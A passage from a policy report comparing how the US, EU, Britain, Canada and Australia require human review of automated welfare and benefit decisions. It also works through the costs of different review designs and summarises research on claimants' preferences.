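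The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Agencies once had to ensure that employees had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to help employees develop that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. The stricter duty to assign oversight to skilled people remains, but it is among the postponed rules.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them. The amendment did not postpone the separate chapter that contains this right, but it did postpone the definition of high-risk systems, on which the right depends. It is therefore disputable whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

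### Britain: permission with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now make most solely automated decisions without needing one of the three exceptions, provided they tell the person about the decision and enable her to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

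The change is smaller for welfare than it looks. The Social Security Act 1998 already let a computer make a benefit decision in place of an official, and one of the exceptions under the old rules was for decisions authorised by law. The 2025 Act may even help some claimants, because it spells out that the right to human intervention also covers those decisions. But the right generally applies after the decision, and the claimant has to invoke it.

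The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could set a demanding standard or declare that a quick approval is enough.

Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation then needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. A disability benefit claim would usually involve health data, but a claim based only on low income might not involve any sensitive data, because poverty is not a sensitive category.

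The Department for Work and Pensions says that staff decide on the requests its advances model flags. The new safeguards do not apply to those decisions if the staff's involvement is meaningful. It is also unclear whether they apply to software that picks existing claimants for review, unless being picked is itself significant enough. A person whom the department reviews repeatedly may therefore have no right to have a human reconsider the decision to pick them.

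### Canada: more impact, more involvement

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and ties human involvement to the effects of a decision. A department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about its system, and publishes the results. The questions include how reversible the decisions are and whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable. The score places the system in one of four levels.

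| Level | Typical effect | Score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and reversible | Up to 25 percent | Not required |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26 to 50 percent | Not required |
| III | High and hard to reverse | 51 to 75 percent | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | 76 percent or more | A person makes the final decision |

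This is a sensible structure, since a person must make the most serious decisions in advance, without anyone having to request a review. The weak point is the line between levels II and III, because a department scores its own system and can deduct 15 percent from the score if it reports enough protective measures. A system that scored 55 percent would then fall below 50, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Measures such as testing and consultation may well make mistakes less likely, but they don't reduce the harm a mistake does to the person affected.

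A missed payment is also easy to misclassify. The department can send the money a month later, so the decision is reversible from its point of view, even though it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. The question about vulnerable people may raise the score, but the effect depends on how honestly and carefully officials answer the other questions.

The directive does not cover the provinces, which run most social assistance for people without other income. As in the United States, the national rules do not cover many programmes poor people depend on most.

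### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers human involvement | Before or after harm | Who must act | Main gaps | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* and *Mathews* | The state ends or cuts a benefit | Before, for welfare | The recipient asks for a hearing | Food-aid renewals; private companies | In force |
| US staffing rule | A decision on food aid or Medicaid eligibility | Before | The state | Automatic procedural denials | In force |
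| US federal AI guidance | High-impact AI in a federal agency | Both | The agency oversees; the person appeals | State-run programmes; waivers | Issued April 2025 |
| Colorado | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | After | The claimant | Fraud prevention; much of health care | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant, solely automated decision | Before, unless an exception applies | The claimant, under most exceptions | Laws that authorise automation | In force; changes under negotiation |
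| EU AI Act | Use of a high-risk AI system | Before | The developer and the agency | Simple rules; review of each case | Delayed to December 2027, or 2030 for older public systems |
| Britain | A significant, solely automated decision | Mostly after | The claimant | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| Canada | An impact score at level III or IV | Before | The department | Lower scores; provincial programmes | In force |

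The strongest promises in the table apply without a request, but most of them are delayed or don't cover the programmes that matter most here. *Goldberg* is the main exception because it applies to state welfare agencies now and stops the loss of benefits before it happens, although the recipient still has to ask for a hearing.

### Who ends up with the review

None of these regimes requires an agency to publish how many people received a human review, broken down by income. From 2028 Colorado's attorney general must report how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many organisations it gave time to correct a violation. Those figures won't include how many claimants asked for a review, were refused one or won. The AI Act requires public bodies to describe the groups a system may affect and their plans for oversight, but not to count the people who later receive it. Canada's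 departments publish their impact assessments, but these too mostly describe what the departments expect to happen.

America's food-aid programme comes a little closer. Federal rules require states to check a sample of refusals and terminations for mistakes, as well as measure the payment error rate. But states face no financial penalty for a high rate of mistaken refusals and terminations, and that rate doesn't show whether a person considered the case.

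The EU's 2026 amendment lets agencies use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to check more kinds of AI system for bias. This could help when too few claimants answer questions about their race, as happened in Britain, but the amendment doesn't apply in Britain and doesn't require anyone to check. Income is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, and benefits agencies already hold it, so privacy law is a poor excuse for not comparing people by income.

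Without such counts, the best guide to who would request a review is who responds to agencies now. Low-income Americans, for example, were much more likely than others to have a tax audit close without any reply from them. This is a good reason to doubt that a right to review on request would reach everyone equally, though it doesn't prove that low-income people would be as slow to request a review of a benefit.

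Appealing can also be risky. A food-aid recipient who keeps her benefits during an appeal must repay them if she loses. If she receives $300 a month and the hearing takes two months, she could owe $600. Even with a 70 percent chance of winning, her expected debt is $180. She can avoid the risk by giving up the benefits while she waits. A person with savings could do that and lose little, but someone who needs the money for food must choose between risking debt and going without.

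Under the GDPR, explicit consent can lift the ban on a solely automated decision, although the person can still ask for human intervention afterwards. Consent must be freely given, and regulators are sceptical that people can freely refuse a public authority. The risk of consent given under pressure is greater with a private lender or landlord. If an automated answer takes a minute and a human one takes a week, someone whose rent is due tomorrow will probably consent to automation, while an applicant with savings can wait for a human decision.

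## What equal oversight would require

A right to ask for a review protects people unequally if only some of them can get by while they wait for the answer. To write a fairer rule, lawmakers first have to decide what it should make equal, which could be the staff time each case gets, the chance that a reviewer catches a mistake, or the harm that remains after the review.

### Minutes, errors or harm

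In this invented example, an agency pays a child allowance to families across a wide range of incomes. It makes 1,000 adverse decisions about families with steady wages and savings, and 1,000 about families with irregular wages and no savings. In each group, 100 decisions are wrong. A wrong decision costs any family $300, but families without savings lose another $200 in late fees. A reviewer can usually check a steady wage from a payslip but often has to call the employer to check an irregular one.

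| What the agency makes equal | Minutes per case (steady, irregular) | Errors caught (steady, irregular) | Harm left (steady, irregular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 20, 20 | 70, 30 | $9,000, $35,000 |
| Chance of catching an error | 20, 60 | 70, 70 | $9,000, $15,000 |
| Harm left after review | 20, 90 | 70, 82 | $9,000, $9,000 |

Giving every case the same review time is the easiest standard to audit, but it helps irregular earners the least. Giving every wrong decision the same chance of correction would still leave them worse off than steady earners, because the same mistake harms them more. The gap would widen if they also received more wrong decisions. If irregular earners received 200 and steady earners 100, correcting 70 percent in each group would leave 60 errors among irregular earners and 30 among steady earners.

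Equal harm comes closest to what matters to the families, but it is hard to measure, and an agency could get near it by treating people worse. If the agency stopped reviewing steady earners and gave everyone else 20 minutes, the remaining harm would be almost equal, at $30,000 for one group and $35,000 for the other, but nobody would be better off.

Lévesque discusses one such remedy, bringing elites into the systems they now escape. A child-protection score could draw on private therapy records and stays at luxury rehabilitation centres as well as Medicaid data. She urges great caution, because wider surveillance does not make a punitive system more helpful. Wider surveillance also would not correct false flags against poor families.

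A sensible rule would therefore guarantee everyone a minimum chance of correction, then put extra staff time where mistakes do the most damage.

The risk of a decision can be hard to judge. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the Australian law professor Carney objects to laws that match safeguards to tiers of risk, as Canada's directive does. He points out that Services Australia's computers wrongly divided people's earnings between benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Each fortnight's error was small enough to look low-risk, but the errors built up over long periods. He adds that officials may misjudge which losses matter, since people who are struggling financially may feel a debt or an accusation more deeply than others do.

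Carney wants regulators to look at harm instead of risk. But an agency that has to choose in advance which cases to review can only estimate the harm, which is a form of risk assessment. His example supports adding up small errors across all the months and people they affect more than it supports abandoning risk.

### What longer reviews buy

Suppose a larger agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, 10,000 of them wrong, and its staff cost $45 an hour. The agency would need about 11 full-time staff to review every decision for ten minutes, or about 65 to review each one for an hour.

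| | Ten-minute reviews | One-hour reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $750,000 | $4.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Errors corrected | 2,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per corrected error | $375 | about $643 | $750 |

The longer review is the better choice only when a wrong refusal does more than $750 of harm, the figure in the last column. If each wrong refusal does $700 of harm, hour-long reviews would still be worth more than their average cost of $643. They would prevent $4.9 million of harm for $4.5 million, a gain of $400,000. But ten-minute reviews would prevent $1.4 million of harm for $750,000, a larger gain of $650,000.

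Many decisions about poor people involve more than $750. Someone wrongly refused $300 a month in food aid has lost more than that by the third month, and the tax credits in the American audit study were worth several times that amount.

The state already owes a benefit to anyone who is entitled to it, so it saves nothing by wrongly withholding the money, just as an employer who forgets to pay someone's wages hasn't saved money. The value of a review should therefore include the benefits it restores as well as the side effects it prevents, such as late fees, hunger or eviction. A finance ministry might object that restoring a benefit only moves money from taxpayers to a household, but counting only the side effects would make long reviews harder to justify.

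The result depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch. The next table holds corrections from ten-minute reviews at 2,000 and varies the number from hour-long reviews.

| Errors corrected by one-hour reviews | Extra corrections | Cost of each extra correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | $3,750 |
| 4,500 | 2,500 | $1,500 |
| 7,000 | 5,000 | $750 |
| 9,000 | 7,000 | about $536 |

A reviewer who can phone the claimant and the employer has a chance of matching the results in the last two rows, but one who spends the hour rereading the same file may do no better than the first row. An hour is also harder to justify if short reviews work well. If ten-minute reviews corrected 5,000 errors and hour-long reviews corrected 7,000, each of the extra 2,000 corrections would cost $1,875.

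These figures leave out the mistakes that reviewers add. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1 percent of the 90,000 correct decisions, 900 people receive money they aren't due.

The agency could also combine the two kinds of review. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each case and pick out 30,000 doubtful ones containing 8,000 of the errors, then spend an hour on each doubtful case and correct 70 percent of those errors. They would correct 5,600 errors for $2.1 million, or $375 each. Spending the full hour on every case instead would correct 1,400 more, at about $1,700 for each additional error. The combined approach works only if reviewers can, in the first ten minutes, catch errors that don't show on paper, which are more common in the cases of people with irregular lives.

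### Automatic approvals, human refusals

One proposal would let software approve claims but leave every refusal to a person. Automatic Medicaid renewal already works partly this way. Under a full version of the rule, Missouri's software could not have refused applicants on day 30 for lack of an interview.

Gilman applies the same idea to money an agency wants back. In her "support-first" model, software may flag a possible overpayment, but a person must decide whether there was one. Officials would not use the word "fraud" until someone had found, on the balance of the evidence, that the claimant meant to cheat. She would also simplify the eligibility rules so that claimants and caseworkers make fewer mistakes.

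The net cost is the cost of reviewing adverse decisions minus what the agency saves on approvals. If software approved 300,000 claims that each used to take staff ten minutes, the agency would save $2.25 million, half the cost of the hour-long reviews in the example.

The best objection is that wrongful approvals hurt people too. A claimant who receives too much may have to repay the excess after spending it, and American states will soon have to pay part of the cost of food aid if their error rates are high. The rule also needs to define approval carefully. Software that awards $200 a month to someone entitled to $300 has refused her a third of her benefit, so a person should check reduced awards as well.

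### Review without a request

Another proposal would send every refusal to someone outside the agency, without the claimant having to appeal. Medicare Advantage does this when an insurer upholds its own denial.

Robodebt shows what can happen when people have to ask for review. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of its 794,000 debts, or roughly 400, reached external review. People had to go through internal review first, and the department often avoided making the formal decision that would have let them go to a tribunal. Tribunal members ruled against the scheme in about 210 cases. The government appealed none of them, which kept the rulings out of public view and let the scheme continue for everyone else.

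Australia has since reformed the system, and Carney tests the reforms by imagining two new schemes. One has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and the other uses sophisticated machine learning. He asks four questions about these schemes.

- **Would people find out that software was involved?** Perhaps. From December 10, 2026, privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they use automated decisions, but not how the systems work. Cabinet papers remain exempt from freedom of information requests.
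- **Could they get a review?** Yes, and the government can no longer keep important rulings out of sight so easily. But claimants must still complete an internal review, for which the department allows itself 49 days and sometimes takes much longer.
- **Would one person's success help others?** It might. The tribunal can now refer a systemic problem to ministers, department heads or an advisory council.
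- **Would the government fix the problem?** The department has three months to report what it has done, but nothing guarantees that it will put things right.

Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, so a similar scheme could raise 260,000 in three months. Carney concludes that welfare software needs a regulator with enforcement powers, which would look for harm without waiting for complaints.

Adding external review of every refusal after internal review would be expensive. In the staffing example, hour-long internal reviews leave about 93,000 refusals in place, 3,000 of them wrong. Spending another hour on each would cost about $4.2 million. If the external reviewers caught half the remaining errors, each correction would cost about $2,800. That might be worth paying when someone stands to lose a home or a course of treatment, but probably not for every small refusal.

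External reviewers also can't correct everything. Australia's tribunal normally follows lawful government policy unless there are strong reasons not to in a particular case. If averaging had been lawful, automatic review might have upheld thousands of debts calculated that way.

### Paying until the review ends

A successful review helps a claimant less if she has already missed the rent by the time it ends. This proposal would continue everyone's payments until their review ends, whereas American food-aid rules require claimants to make a prompt request first.

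*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, suggests that agencies consider presuming a positive decision whenever they can't oversee the software in time. This could also protect new applicants, who have no existing payments to continue.

If all 100,000 adverse decisions in the example would stop a benefit of $300 a month, each week of continued payment would cost about $6.9 million, including $6.2 million for people who turn out not to be entitled. That is more than a year of hour-long reviews would cost, although the agency might recover some of it. The agency would have a strong reason to be quick, because it would bear the cost of delay instead of the claimant. Doubling the review staff would pay for itself if it shortened the wait for a review decision by a week.

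The proposal has two serious drawbacks. The first is that people who lose are left with a debt. An agency could limit that debt by writing off anything it paid after missing its own deadline.

Theft is harder to deal with. Gilman thinks governments greatly exaggerate fraud by poor people, but she cites an estimate that criminals stole between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment insurance during the pandemic, often using other people's identities. A presumption in favour of every new claim would make such theft easier. Agencies could check identity before they pay, but those checks need limits too. When the Social Security Administration ran AI fraud checks on telephone claims, it delayed claims and found only two out of 110,000 that were probably fraudulent.

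### Time and authority for reviewers

Requiring staff to review decisions does not by itself give them enough time to do it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies set a reasonable workload for each reviewer and hire more reviewers as the number of automated decisions grows. They also want agencies to state how much authority reviewers have. For example, someone reviewing a disabled person's home care hours might be allowed to replace the software's figure, or only to adjust it within a margin. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet established which form of oversight works best in benefits agencies, or what training reviewers need.

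They also warn that the cost of oversight will probably offset the savings agencies expect from software. In the staffing example, software that saves 40 minutes of work on each adverse decision would save $3 million, but the hour-long reviews would cost $4.5 million. The agency might still want the software for its greater consistency, but could no longer justify it as a way to save money on these decisions.

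A minimum review time is easy to evade, since a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else, and it wastes time on simple cases. A better rule would require specific steps, such as speaking to the claimant, as Australian officers had to do before a cancellation, and looking at the claimant's original documents as well as the software's summary.

Even good reviewers can hide a software fault by correcting it one case at a time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that regularly awards too few hours of home care to people with cerebral palsy. Caseworkers could override it each time, but someone with the authority to change the software should fix it for everyone. They also recommend that managers investigate any sudden drop in overrides, because staff may have stopped checking.

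### Who should be an exception

Some people need a person to look at their case before any decision is made. Lévesque argues that open debate, not power, should settle who can avoid a harmful automated system. She cites Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, who propose a "right to be an exception" to rules drawn from data. In their view, the case for an exemption depends on how well the system accounts for the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

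The warehouse worker whose hours change every week has a strong claim to human review on all three grounds. Software that compares monthly averages is poorly suited to her irregular hours, its result is uncertain, and a mistake could leave her unable to pay rent. A celebrity whose post breaks a platform's rules might also have a claim, but not because of his fame.

The most direct remedy Lévesque considers is to offer human treatment to everyone. She points to the EU's limits on automated decisions and to a Californian law that stops companies from penalising people who opt out of data tracking. A similar rule for benefits would have to deal with waiting times, because a much slower queue for people who choose a human would in effect penalise them.

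The main difficulty is scale, as her example of Meta shows. She likes the idea of Meta giving all its users the extra review it gives to important ones, but doubts that the review would still be meaningful. A right that people must claim would also favour those who know about it. An agency could avoid both problems by applying the criteria itself, for instance by sending every claim with irregular earnings to a caseworker.

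### Publishing the results by income

To find out whether any of this reaches poor people, agencies would have to publish how many adverse decisions they review and reverse at each income level. Lévesque wants organisations to report what proportion of people they exempt from automation, who those people are and how they were chosen. Her model is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms must report how many human moderators they have for each EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is.

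Gilman wants agencies and their software suppliers to publish figures on accusations, appeals and errors by race, ethnicity, gender, age, disability and place. Income is not on her list, perhaps because nearly everyone in the programmes she studies is poor. For the same reason, figures from one benefit would be of little use for comparing how rich and poor people are treated. That comparison would require governments to publish matching figures for programmes that serve better-off people, such as tax relief. This kind of reporting is feasible, since the IRS already publishes audit figures by income and type.

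Agencies can lower a reversal rate simply by reversing fewer decisions, so they should also recheck a random sample of decisions. If a careful recheck takes three hours, 1,000 of them cost $135,000. With an error rate near 10 percent, the margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or 2 percentage points. Rechecking 1,000 decisions in each of five income groups would cost $675,000, less than the ten-minute reviews in the example. The rechecks would help few claimants directly, but they could expose a faulty rule that affects thousands.

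### Deciding not to use a tool

If a tool is bad enough, the best oversight is to stop using it. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after its pilot, and Green would require every agency to justify a tool before adopting it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also start by asking whether software suits the task at all.

Gilman would make testing before launch a legal requirement and rule out any tool too complicated to explain. Simple tools need testing too, and she cites an audit that found major coding errors that contradicted the law in a state's screening tool for five benefit programmes. Contracts would let agencies cancel a system that performed badly without paying a penalty, and would make suppliers pay the state when accusations proved unfounded. These payments would give suppliers a reason to avoid false positives, but suppliers might raise their prices or flag so few people that real theft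 got through.

Carney would also reject any supplier that refused to disclose how its system affects claimants. The government would have to build its own system, even at a higher price.

Doing without a tool means losing whatever it would have achieved. Huq's argument implies that a fair test would compare the tool with the staff who would otherwise do the work, as Amsterdam did, rather than with perfection. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than testing. Australia's government expected Robodebt to save at least A$4 billion, and Carney doubts that any government would reveal a plan that large early enough for outsiders to test it.

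### What claimants want

Officials often defend automation by saying that claimants want quick decisions. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 participants that tested how much accuracy people would give up for speed.

In the first study, Americans compared a public servant who took eight weeks with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. On average, they would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In a similar study of Universal Credit in Britain, the figure was 5 points. In both countries, claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. This difference was modest but appeared in every combination of speed and accuracy.

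In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave accuracy about 9 percent less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half the weight. Their reluctance therefore doesn't seem to come from caring more about accuracy. They care less about speed than outsiders suppose, which is surprising, since they are the ones who wait. Dong and colleagues think claimants may care about something else that the studies did not measure.

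Telling some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference to their preferences, even though they believed it. This is a reason to doubt that adding an appeal will make an unpopular system acceptable, but the appeal may still help the people who use it.

All the choices in the studies were hypothetical, and the AI was never more accurate than the public servants. The results therefore don't show how claimants would feel about software that made fewer mistakes than people.

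Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants earned a little extra for accurate guesses. There was no credible evidence that people who had claimed other benefits or knew a claimant guessed more accurately. Officials and campaigners who want to know what claimants think should ask them.

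Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would involve benefit recipients from the planning stage, pay them for their time without reducing their benefits, and give them formal powers, including at least the power to obtain information from agencies and contractors. Carney, however, thinks governments mostly use consultation to win approval for plans they have already made, and that recipients have real influence only if they can help decide whether to automate at all. Because governments tend to keep large savings measures secret until they announce them, he suggests launching such schemes as trials that can still be changed.

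Amsterdam's experience supports his doubts about consultation, since the city piloted Smart Check even though the recipients it consulted opposed it. Recipients would have more influence if, before testing a tool, an agency had to publish the standard the tool must meet, and if the agency needed their agreement to keep a tool that failed.
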